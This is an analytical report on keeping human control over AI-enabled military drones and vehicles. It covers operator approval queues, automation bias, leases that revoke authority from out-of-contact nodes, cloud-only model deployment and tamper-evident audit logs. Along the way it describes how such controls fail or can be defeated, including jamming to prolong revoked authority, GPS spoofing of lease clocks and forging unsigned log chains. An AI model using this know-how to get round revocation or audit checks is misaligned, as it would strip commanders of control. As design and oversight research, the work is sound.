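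The model probably understates how long requests wait for the operator, because requests in a battle come in bunches. If a jammer shuts down and ten nodes send requests at the same time, the operator reaches the tenth after three minutes.

| Change | Average answer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 s | Most requests expire |
| A second operator on the same queue | 26.5 s | Another trained person on every shift |
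| 41 requests an hour instead of 120 | 30 s | Two thirds of the questions |
| Reviews of just under 14 s | 30 s | Less chance of noticing an error |
| Silence counts as consent | 30 s at most | Unanswered requests go ahead |

The last three changes are tempting because designers can make them without hiring anybody. Removing the triggers that fire most often is the easiest way to get from 120 requests to 41, but a trigger may fire often because the node often has trouble interpreting its inputs. Shortening the review keeps every question and signature, so the log looks the same as before. If silence counts as consent, the 38% of requests that would have expired become actions that nobody approved. The figures in the table are averages, so even with a second operator, fewer triggers or shorter reviews, more than a quarter of requests would miss the deadline.

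### The Patriot losses of 2003

The two Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq killed three people. The official findings give more detail about the information available to the crews.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its IFF, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault its crew did not know about. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The rules for classifying such missiles covered types from all over the world, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

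The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites ten seconds for the same case, but the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. If the board is right, a legal minimum of five or even 20 seconds would have made no difference. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board considered that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central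 Command concluded the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

Eleven days later the victim was a US Navy F/A-18. One battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and also misidentified it. The summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the operators as "increasingly confident", because three reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. (According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the director meant only to ready the launchers.) Both batteries used the same type of radar and software and were talking to each other, so their reports were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be. A third or fourth approver of this kind would have made everyone more confident without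 adding any information.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, looks for earlier causes. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated after a general complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not include this warning. The Army's own board criticised training built on "rote drills", and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who mostly did what the Army had taught them.

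Patriot's error rate also depends on the denominator. US units made eleven engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. A crew could reasonably have come to trust the system after watching it handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks, but they would have learned little about its reliability on the few tracks where it recommended firing.

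The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, better identification equipment and shared data. The extra control would have helped little without the data, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire.

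### Experiments on advice from machines

The Patriot crews had a form of *automation bias*, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Accident reports cannot show how common this bias is, because nobody investigates when an operator correctly overrules the machine. Experiments can measure how often it occurs, though with less realistic stakes.

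In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were directing drone strikes. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinion was random. Participants also saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

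| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when it agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

In the online experiment, disagreement from a random source left people doing worse than a coin toss. Agreement was also harmful because it raised confidence by about 16 points among people who kept their answer, although it carried no information.

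The participants were unsure of their own memory, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, changing their answers would have been sensible, so the result doesn't show that they were foolish. They misjudged the robot's reliability and couldn't correct the mistake because nobody told them which answers had been right. Operators who never learn what their approved shots hit can't correct such a mistake either. The vehicle's operator is worse off in one respect, because the participants formed a view before they heard the robot, while under R3 the operator starts from the AI's request. Holbrook and colleagues point out that they did not set out to model real military target identification.

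*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested far more people, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, sometimes a wrong one, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among beginners. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make operators more trusting than no course at all. But the study measured what people already knew rather than training them, so the pattern could have other causes.

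These rates are lower than those of Holbrook and colleagues, but they measure something different. They seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and so gave no reason to change it. They also count switches to correct and wrong suggestions alike, so they measure how much people rely on the AI, which is a bias only when they rely on it too much.

Neither study used trained operators, and both deliberately gave people advice that was often wrong. An operator in 2026 is more likely to work with an AI that is nearly always right. If 1% of the 120 requests an hour are wrong, there is a wrong one about every 50 minutes, and an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time. Twelve rounds with a random robot can't test how carefully an operator reads the two-hundredth good request in a row.

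### The dispute over the final yes

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for more than final human approval. They recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process, and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. They worry that corrupt or outdated data in an AI system can pass straight into a decision to strike. They also warn that automation bias and the loss of unpractised skills, among other things, weaken review, so they ask for training, testing and readable records of the AI's reasoning.

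The memo doesn't include an estimate of the operator time this proposal would need. If each of the 120 requests an hour had to pass three stages, operators would have to do 360 reviews an hour. Even at 20 seconds each, those reviews would take up all of two operators' time.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable exactly where people most want it. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A soldier or a drone then sees a white van, which may carry explosives or a family. His argument runs as follows:

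1. People say that only a human can read the context, such as how the van moves and what it is near.
2. If those cues are regular enough to guide a person, designers can put them into a model.
3. If they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing.
4. A situation too new for the model is probably too new for a hurried operator as well.
5. Any method must trade missed threats against harm to civilians, and a force should settle that trade in advance, through doctrine and law, so that it doesn't vary from one operator to the next.

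He concludes that human judgement belongs mainly in the design of the system. Operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual shots. Responsibility would extend to the engineers and procurement officers, and its degree would depend on the distinctions military law already makes between mistakes, negligence and intent.

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third, because the operator may know something that the model was never given, such as a phone call from a unit that has just searched the van. Santoro partly allows for this, since he rejects override by a person with "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument depends mostly on that qualification. A person may also interpret the same picture differently. An operator could recognise at a glance a bus that the vehicle's detector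 has labelled as a launcher, because people and neural networks make different mistakes.

Systemic failure is also hard for an operator to detect. If the share of wrong shots doubled from 1% to 2%, there would be one extra wrong shot in every hundred. The operator would need hundreds of shots, and reliable reports of what each had hit, to notice the change.

The Patriot findings support both sides. The overly broad classification rules were a design error, and correcting them before the war might have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew did. But the board also thought a better-informed crew would probably have recognised the aircraft.

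In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense in May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University raise a different objection, arguing that the final human approval comes too late. By then algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, which limits what the human can choose. Suppose the drone has found three launchers and its software has sent the vehicle to a spot from which it can hit only one. The operator can approve or refuse that shot, but can no longer choose the launcher that threatens a town. Requiring approval for every earlier step would restore that choice but lose the speed that makes the AI attractive.

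The article proposes building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply to every automated choice. It describes an AI's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, with lasting goals as the slow components and reactions to events as the fast ones. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component. This is more an analogy than a design, since the article doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or turn an order into weights, and it reports no test. Encoding intent also brings back the problem of whether a formula matches what the commander meant.

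*Losing the Loop* (2026) opens by attacking final human approval but does not call for abolishing it. The paper keeps mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and calls passive monitoring insufficient, which conflicts with Santoro's approach, where operators mainly watch.

Annett and Giordano also read Directive 3000.09 differently from Santoro. They take it to require human involvement in any lethal engagement by AI, while Santoro says it doesn't require a human in the loop for every use of force. Santoro's reading is closer to the text, which permits weapons that select their own targets.

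Much of this dispute is about how many wrong requests a force's reviewers catch and how many right ones they refuse, both of which the force could measure.

### Testing the reviewers

The override rate, the share of requests that a reviewer refuses, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 100 requests, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

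| Reviewer | Wrong requests refused | Right requests refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines each target | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 10% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% |

The random reviewer blocks nine right shots for every wrong one, the same ratio that a jammed link produced under the consent rule. An override rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

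To separate these cases, the force has to know the right answer to some requests. It can plant requests that should be refused, as airports use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A planted request might show a launcher that is really a decoy, or a building whose military record is out of date. This is fairly safe during operations, because a planted request can carry a number that no vehicle has issued, so nothing fires if the reviewer approves it. The force also needs a sample of requests it knows should be approved, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

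A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. At six planted requests an hour, a sample of 50 takes a little over eight hours. The planted requests also lengthen the queue. Raising the load from 120 to 126 requests an hour increases the average wait from 40 seconds to about 47, which slightly worsens the reviewer performance being measured.

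Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. If genuine errors make up 1% of requests and planted ones add another 5%, reviewers see errors far more often than usual and may stay more alert. A force could check for this by planting fewer errors in some weeks and comparing the results. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. A reviewer who spots a bus labelled as a launcher may still approve a strike on a school that the database lists as a barracks, because nothing on the screen contradicts the database.

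More detailed tests can show which of the four requirements is missing. To test time, the force can compare catch rates when reviewers have 10, 20 and 60 seconds. To test information, it can give only some reviewers a second source, such as a recent satellite image. To separate competence from automation bias, it can have reviewers judge some targets before they see the AI's recommendation, as participants did in the robot experiments. If reviewers recognise the decoy when they work alone but approve it when the AI calls it a launcher, more training in recognising launchers won't help much.

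Freedom to refuse is harder to test in a laboratory because the pressure comes from the organisation. For example, a force might require a written justification for each refusal but none for approvals, or promote the operators whose units destroy the most targets. To measure the effect of pressure, the force can plant errors during exercises in which a commander is on the radio pressing for approval to fire, and compare the results with those from a quiet shift. If the same reviewers catch nine errors in ten on the quiet shift but five in ten under pressure from the commander, they can recognise a bad target but don't feel able to refuse it.

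## Central authority over nodes out of contact

Headquarters wants every node to follow the same current rules, and it wants to be able to withdraw a node's authority at once, for example when a ceasefire begins or somebody finds a serious mistake in the list of protected sites. A node out of contact can't receive new rules or a withdrawal order, or check whether either has been issued. Escalation doesn't solve this, because it covers only particular actions. Between those actions, the drone can fly, film and send pictures to the vehicle for hours without needing anyone's approval.

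### A revocation that cannot arrive

In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that a system of computers sharing data can't guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may split into parts that can't exchange messages. Designers of such systems usually want both *consistency*, which means that whoever reads the data gets the latest value anyone has written, and *availability*, which means that every working computer eventually answers every request.

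For the drone, the shared data can be a single word, "valid" or "revoked". Their argument then compares two outages:

- In outage A, headquarters changes nothing. The drone checks its own copy, finds "valid" and carries on.
- In outage B, headquarters revokes the drone's authority at 14:00. At 14:01 the drone checks its copy. No message has got through, so the copy still reads "valid".

The drone has received the same information in both outages, so it has to do the same thing in both. If it carries on, it acts on withdrawn authority in B, and if it stops, it also stops in A, where nothing was wrong. A more capable AI doesn't help unless the decision to withdraw authority has some effect the drone can observe, such as gunfire stopping after a ceasefire.

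The designer can choose differently for each action, so that the drone keeps filming while the vehicle's gun stays locked. The theorem also allows both guarantees while the link works, apart from message delay, but an enemy with a jammer can control when the link works.

### R4 as a formula

The usual compromise is a lease, an idea that Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. Headquarters signs a renewal at regular intervals, and each renewal is good for a fixed time D. For node n, R4 is

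act(a) → a is part of the return home, or ◆≤D renew(n)

The time runs from when headquarters signs, so a renewal that arrives late doesn't expire any later. As with R3, the monitor can enforce this formula from its own record.

Headquarters can end a node's authority without contacting it by letting its lease expire, whereas a revocation has to reach the node to work. Jamming blocks renewals as well as revocations, so an enemy can't prolong withdrawn authority indefinitely by cutting the link. Suppose headquarters signs a 15-minute renewal at 13:58 and decides at 14:00 to end the mission. It sends a revocation and signs no more renewals. Even if it never hears from the drone again, it knows the drone will have turned for home by 14:13, when the lease expires.

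R3 still requires an authorisation for each shot when a vehicle holds a lease. That authorisation expires after 120 seconds, so it limits a cut-off vehicle's gun more tightly than a 15-minute lease does. The lease matters more for flying, filming and jamming, and for permissions to attack a class of targets, which a commander might sign for 12 hours. Under R4, such a permission stops working when the lease runs out. A commander who signs one for an expected long outage therefore has to extend the lease to match, and gives up the power to cancel the permission during that time.

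### Fifteen minutes or sixty

Suppose headquarters renews every 5 minutes, and again as soon as a lost link returns. Outages last 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage that has already lasted a while is no more likely to end in the next minute than a new one. When the link drops, u minutes have passed since the last renewal, where u can be anything from 0 to 5. The node has D − u minutes left, and the outage lasts longer than that with probability e^(−(D − u)/10). Averaged over all values of u, this gives

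share of outages that halt the node = 2 × (e^0.5 − 1) × e^(−D/10) ≈ 1.3 × e^(−D/10)

Here "halt" means the node must abandon its task and return home. The table's last column assumes that headquarters revokes the node's authority at a random moment during an outage, and that the node stops when the lease expires or the link returns, whichever comes first.

| Lease | Outages that halt the node | Revoked authority survives at most | On average |
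|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 48% | 10 min | 1.7 min |
| 15 min | 29% | 15 min | 3.5 min |
| 30 min | 6% | 30 min | 7.6 min |
| 60 min | 0.3% | 60 min | 9.8 min |

Lengthening the lease from 15 to 60 minutes makes halts about ninety times rarer, while revoked authority lasts less than three times as long on average. These figures favor the longer lease, but they assume that outages end by themselves. An enemy who learns the length of the lease can choose how long to jam. Sixteen minutes of jamming sends home every node with a 15-minute lease. A 60-minute lease forces the enemy to jam for an hour, which gives the force time to find and attack the jammer, but it also lets the jammer keep a revoked node working for up to an hour.

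A halt usually ends the drone's mission. After the lease expires, the outage lasts another 10 minutes on average, and the flight home from the far side of the clinic takes about four and a half minutes. In roughly two out of three cases, the drone will be home before the link returns, and it will have lost sight of the launcher.

Renewing more often helps a little. With a renewal every minute, a 15-minute lease halts the node in 23% of outages instead of 29%. Separate leases help more. Headquarters could give the vehicle's weapon a 15-minute lease and its cameras a one-hour lease, so that in most outages the force would lose some firepower but keep its view of the area. R4 doesn't currently allow this, because it sends the whole node home.

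### Whose clock

A lease works only if the node and headquarters agree on how much time has passed. The drift of an ordinary quartz clock hardly matters. At 20 parts per million, it amounts to 0.02 seconds in 15 minutes and less than a second in 12 hours.

Setting the clock is a bigger risk. If the monitor takes the time from GPS, an enemy who transmits false signals can set the clock back ten minutes and extend the lease by as much, or set it forward and send the drone home. The monitor should therefore count time with its own oscillator and never accept a correction that sets it back. If the computer restarts in flight and can't determine how long it was off, the monitor should treat the lease as expired. Headquarters has to add the largest possible clock error to its waiting time. If the clocks can differ by 5 seconds, it has to wait 15 minutes and 5 seconds before assuming that a 15-minute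 lease has ended.

In another design, the drone sends a numbered request for renewal and counts the lease from the moment it sent the request. Headquarters can sign the renewal only after that, so the drone's count always runs out first, provided both clocks run at nearly the same rate. They don't have to show the same time of day. The drawback is that the drone has to transmit. A drone under orders to stay silent can only listen for renewals, so its clock must agree with the one at headquarters.

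### Nodes with different rules

Suppose headquarters adds a field hospital to R2's list at 14:00, turning version 7 of the rules into version 8. The drone receives the update, but jamming stops it from reaching the vehicle. Both monitors evaluate their rules correctly, so the drone now stays 1 km from the hospital, while the vehicle's monitor would still allow a shot 300 m from it if an operator had authorised that shot at 13:59.

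A lease can also limit how long the vehicle acts under outdated rules. If each renewal names a version and headquarters renews only the current one, the vehicle can act under version 7 only until its present lease ends. The drone may be able to deliver version 8 sooner over a local link. Headquarters' signature lets the vehicle check that nobody has altered the rules on the way. If the vehicle accepts only higher version numbers, an enemy can't get it to accept an old set.

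Some changes also have to happen in a particular order. Suppose headquarters wants to take a strip of land out of the drone's area and give it to a neighbouring artillery unit. If it sends both orders at once and the drone is out of contact, the drone may be flying over the strip when the guns open fire. Headquarters should first withdraw the strip from the drone, then let the artillery fire only after the drone has confirmed, or after the old lease has run out and the drone has had time to fly clear. With a 60-minute lease, one drone out of contact could delay the artillery by more than an hour.

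Keeping two nodes in step is manageable, but keeping a large fleet in step is much harder. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 47 experts on civil drones. According to the report, research on methods for keeping large fleets in agreement despite intermittent links and faulty or hostile members will take three to five years.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

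*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a legal and technical system for governing AI agents in business, government and defence. The architecture registers each AI system to an identified person or organisation and binds the AI system to contracts, mandates or orders. Some paragraphs of these documents are paired with a rule that a program can check. A *legal interlock*, which does the job of the monitor, evaluates the rules before the AI acts. A *control plane*, which headquarters runs in a military system, holds the current status of every registered AI system.

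The responsible officer makes most decisions in advance, when approving these documents. Blycha and colleagues compare the officer to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. They say any trade within those settings can fairly be attributed to the investor. They acknowledge that anything the clauses leave out is unrestricted.

Their military example is a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an uncrewed aircraft flies a search-and-rescue mission in the Alps or similar mountains, where its link is likely to drop. The mission plan has six checkable clauses:

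- Four *edge clauses* run on a dedicated chip in the aircraft. The control plane sends them before launch, and the chip refuses any manoeuvre outside them, with or without a link.
- Two *cloud clauses* run on the control plane. It applies them to the records that the aircraft sends back when the link returns.

During an outage, only the edge clauses can prevent a violation. A cloud clause can reveal one afterwards, which may be enough for a rule about search patterns but would be too late for a rule about firing. If the vehicle used this design, R1 to R4 would all have to be edge clauses.

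Revocation works quickly while there is a link. The control plane cancels the AI's credential, the signed proof of its authority, along with every credential derived from it. Revoking a system that directs ten drones therefore also ends the drones' authority. An aircraft out of contact receives the revocation only when the link returns. Until then, the limits in the mission plan determine when its authority ends. Credentials have expiry dates, and a "call-home clause" can require contact at set intervals, so the authority works like a lease. According to Blycha and colleagues, the expiry date sets the longest time for which anyone can still rely on a revoked credential.

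The system also records when authority legally ended and when the machine stopped. If those times are 14:00 and 14:12, an investigator at least knows which twelve minutes to examine. Lawyers have long dealt with the same delay between people. At common law, someone who revokes an agent's authority can still be bound by deals the agent later makes with a third party who acts in good faith and doesn't know the authority was revoked.

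The interlock can refer serious decisions to a person. The AI can't suppress or redirect the question, and approval covers only the action described. If too many questions arrive, the system narrows what the AI may do or requires a second approver. In a battle, nodes would then lose permissions or wait longer for answers just when they needed approval most often, though the rule may suit an office. The paper also provides for engagements that need approval from both a commander's interlock and a legal officer's. A node that can't reach both would have to hold its fire.

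For everything else, each side reports which rule version it applied, but the system compares the versions only after the action. In the hospital example, the shot would land before the system recorded that the vehicle had used version 7.

Blycha and colleagues say they are running a simulation on a supercomputer to compare their system with existing controls, but have no results yet. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also acknowledge that they still have to specify how an interlock should behave when it can't reach the control plane, and how long its last copy of the rules should remain valid. These are the main questions for an edge system, and the lease calculation suggests that any answer will have drawbacks.

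### Keeping the model in the cloud

Another option is to keep the AI model off the node. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms on which the company agreed in late February to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) According to the statement, the deployment is cloud-only, meaning OpenAI runs the models in data centres and not on edge devices, "where there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons".

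OpenAI gives two reasons for limiting the agreement to the cloud. First, it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model at the edge, so models available only in the cloud can't power them. Second, it says that running the models centrally lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its limits, and update those checks at any time. The checks include *classifiers*, programs that sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden kinds.

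Running the model only in the cloud gives up availability for consistency, in Gilbert and Lynch's terms. Every request goes to the current model with the current safeguards, and the cloud operator can cut off access in seconds. A node without a link has no model, as if the lease had zero length, but its autopilot and other on-board software keep running, so it still needs rules for those.

Critics answered that the cloud and the edge are hard to separate. According to The Atlantic, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Anthropic considered the distinction "less a wall and more of a gradient". Mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's messages, can connect a battlefield to a data centre, and a military will want to keep that connection because it makes the drones more capable. Hvylya's *A Gradient, Not a Wall*, also citing The Atlantic, says Anthropic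 rejected a similar compromise hours before OpenAI accepted one.

Transformer also quotes a report in The Verge that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud. A cloud model could compare three rocket launchers, choose one and send its position to the vehicle. If the link then failed, a small detector on board could still find the launcher and aim the gun. OpenAI's model could therefore choose the target without running on the vehicle. Transformer says drones of the kind already used in Ukraine often divide the work this way, with a simple vision model on a cheap on-board computer.

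This objection refutes the claim that cloud-only deployment keeps a model out of autonomous attacks. OpenAI's argument still holds for a weapon that has to choose new targets after it loses contact, because a model in a distant data centre can't choose them.

The Verge's source also pointed out that a classifier can't confirm whether a person reviewed a target before the strike, because it works on the model's inputs and outputs and the review happens elsewhere. A signed authorisation that the vehicle checks under R3 would provide evidence of the review, though it would not prove that the person had thought about the target. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose users spent less than a minute on each target it generated.

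The contract's wording is also narrower than OpenAI's summary. OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its limits, but the contract forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to select and engage targets without further human input. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) said that nothing published so far would stop the department from changing its policies later.

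OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes can't loosen it. The dispute is over which version of the rules applies. The published extract names the directive of 25 January 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control has no date. Other parts of the contract may settle the point. The answer could soon matter, because the June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The system that Blycha and colleagues propose would apply the version in force at the time of the action, unless the parties chose an older one, and would record which version it used.

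A cloud-only agreement also doesn't cover models that anyone can download. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites a February Bloomberg report that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-source models. OpenAI told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with its usage policy. But once someone has copied a model onto a drone, the model's developer can't update, monitor or withdraw it.

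### State control over suppliers' models

Cloud deployment gives the supplier some of the power that headquarters wants for itself. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If it did so during an operation, the force would lose access to the AI without having ordered the revocation.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, respond to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon with a design meant to keep that power with the state. They identify five ways in which a supplier can restrict a military customer, none of which requires bad intentions:

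- It builds refusals into the model or its terms of use.
- It updates the model, which changes its recommendations and its errors.
- It can withdraw or limit access, or raise the price.
- It knows why the model suppressed an answer, and the customer may not.
- Its product gradually shapes how the customer's staff work and what they expect.

They use "decision sovereignty" to mean the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are divided among models, which version runs, when the system refuses or escalates, what it logs, and who approves the final action. A force can have a person approve every strike and still lack this control if the supplier's model determines which options that person gets.

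In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only supply analysis, in a common format. State-owned software sends tasks to the models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and submits the results to a person for approval. The force can then replace a model without changing its rules. The force also needs a reduced mode for times when no approved model is available. Wei and Shu note that a system that shuts down in such cases may be safer than one that carries on, but leaves the force stranded if it has no replacement. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

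Replacing a model would be easier for some of the drone's rules than for others. The proof for R1 holds whichever model proposes the route, but the detector's error rates are specific to one model. A replacement might miss more launchers or flag more buses, and operators would have to learn its typical mistakes. Blycha and colleagues treat an unauthorised update to a model as grounds for revoking the system's authority, because the updated system is not the one lawyers reviewed. A force that wants to switch quickly must therefore test and review the replacement beforehand, and do so again as the models change.

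Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, report no experiment and withhold their internal methods as trade secrets, so readers can't judge how well the state-owned layer would work. They also take no position on who was right in the dispute that prompted the paper. If models were replaceable, the Pentagon could get around a reliability objection like Anthropic's by switching to a supplier that didn't raise it. The state is legally responsible for its weapons, which is a good reason for it to have the final say, but the new supplier's model might be no more reliable.

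## Audit records from disconnected nodes

A force that switches to another supplier's model will want to know whether the new one behaves better and, after a disputed shot, why the vehicle fired. If the node was out of contact, nobody at headquarters was watching, so investigators have to work from records, most of which the node wrote itself.

### What an auditor needs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, calls for logs that let authorised people reconstruct an agent's decisions afterwards. The logs should cover inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the agent rejected. For the 24-second escalation in the running example, an auditor would need at least this:

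| Needed | Example | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera frames, launcher at (9.1, 6.0), vehicle at (7.4, 6.2), clock time | Drone and vehicle |
| Versions | Detector 3.2, rules version 8 | Vehicle |
| Verdicts | R1 true; R2 true, nearest site 3.5 km from the target; R3 false until second 24; R4 true | Monitor |
| Question | Request 417, one shot at target 12, second 0 | Monitor |
| What the operator saw | The screen from second 2 to second 22 | Operator's console |
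| Answer | Signed approval of request 417, second 22 | Operator's console |
| Action | One round fired, second 25 | Vehicle |

The entry for R2 includes the distance as well as the verdict, so the auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the site list with a later map. The vehicle can't record what the operator saw. It may have sent a sharp image that the link compressed to a blur, so the console has to save its own screen. The request number connects the two records.

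The auditor also needs a precise claim to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to name its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every shot" does not meet these requirements. "Every round the vehicle fired in March had an authorisation for that target, signed at most 120 seconds earlier" comes much closer. One proven exception refutes this claim, but confirming it requires evidence that no shot is missing from the records. If the records can neither confirm nor refute the claim, the verdict is "undecidable".

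### Chaining the entries

A *hash function* turns any amount of data into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes entry 500 of 1,000 from "refused" to "approved", the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later one. Headquarters will notice the difference if it already has the original thousandth hash. Otherwise, the forger can recompute the last 501 hashes in well under a second, and the chain will look intact.

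A chip with a secret key and a counter makes tampering with the record much harder. For each entry, the chip raises the counter by one and signs the new count together with the new hash. The counter never goes down. A forger who rewrites entry 500 after the chip has signed 1,000 entries can only get a signature numbered 1,001, so the record will have no valid entry 500. Deleting the last 100 entries can also be detected if the chip survives, because its counter still reads 1,000.

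An attacker who takes over the logging software can make the chip sign false entries from then on. Hash chains protect only what the node logged before the takeover, a limit that *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) traces to early work on secure logging. Few AI agents have even this much protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades records as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, or signed. It reports that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

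### Which software wrote them

A valid signature shows that the node's chip signed an entry, but not which software requested the signature. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a record to a logbook that the crew write themselves. An aircraft's flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

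*Attestation*, a signed statement by hardware of which software and rule set a node is running, supplies part of what the logbook lacks. Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. As the computer starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the hash to a register in the chip:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the program)

The final value depends on every program and on their order. To check the node, headquarters sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register values. Headquarters compares the values with those of the approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

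Sokolov also put the hash of an action's recorded outcome into the signed statement, and tested four cases. The checking program accepted a correct statement and detected a changed model, an old statement sent again, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. The test used a software emulation of the chip and a stand-in value for the model, so it shows the protocol can work but not that real hardware would resist an attack. *Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype for delivery drones that measures the start-up software in a protected part of the processor, so that an aviation authority could check it. Neither design would necessarily reveal an attack on the software after take-off.

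A node out of contact can't receive a random number from headquarters. Headquarters could instead put a new number in every lease renewal. The node's next statement would then have to be later than that renewal, though headquarters couldn't tell how much later. The drone and the vehicle could also check each other over a local link.

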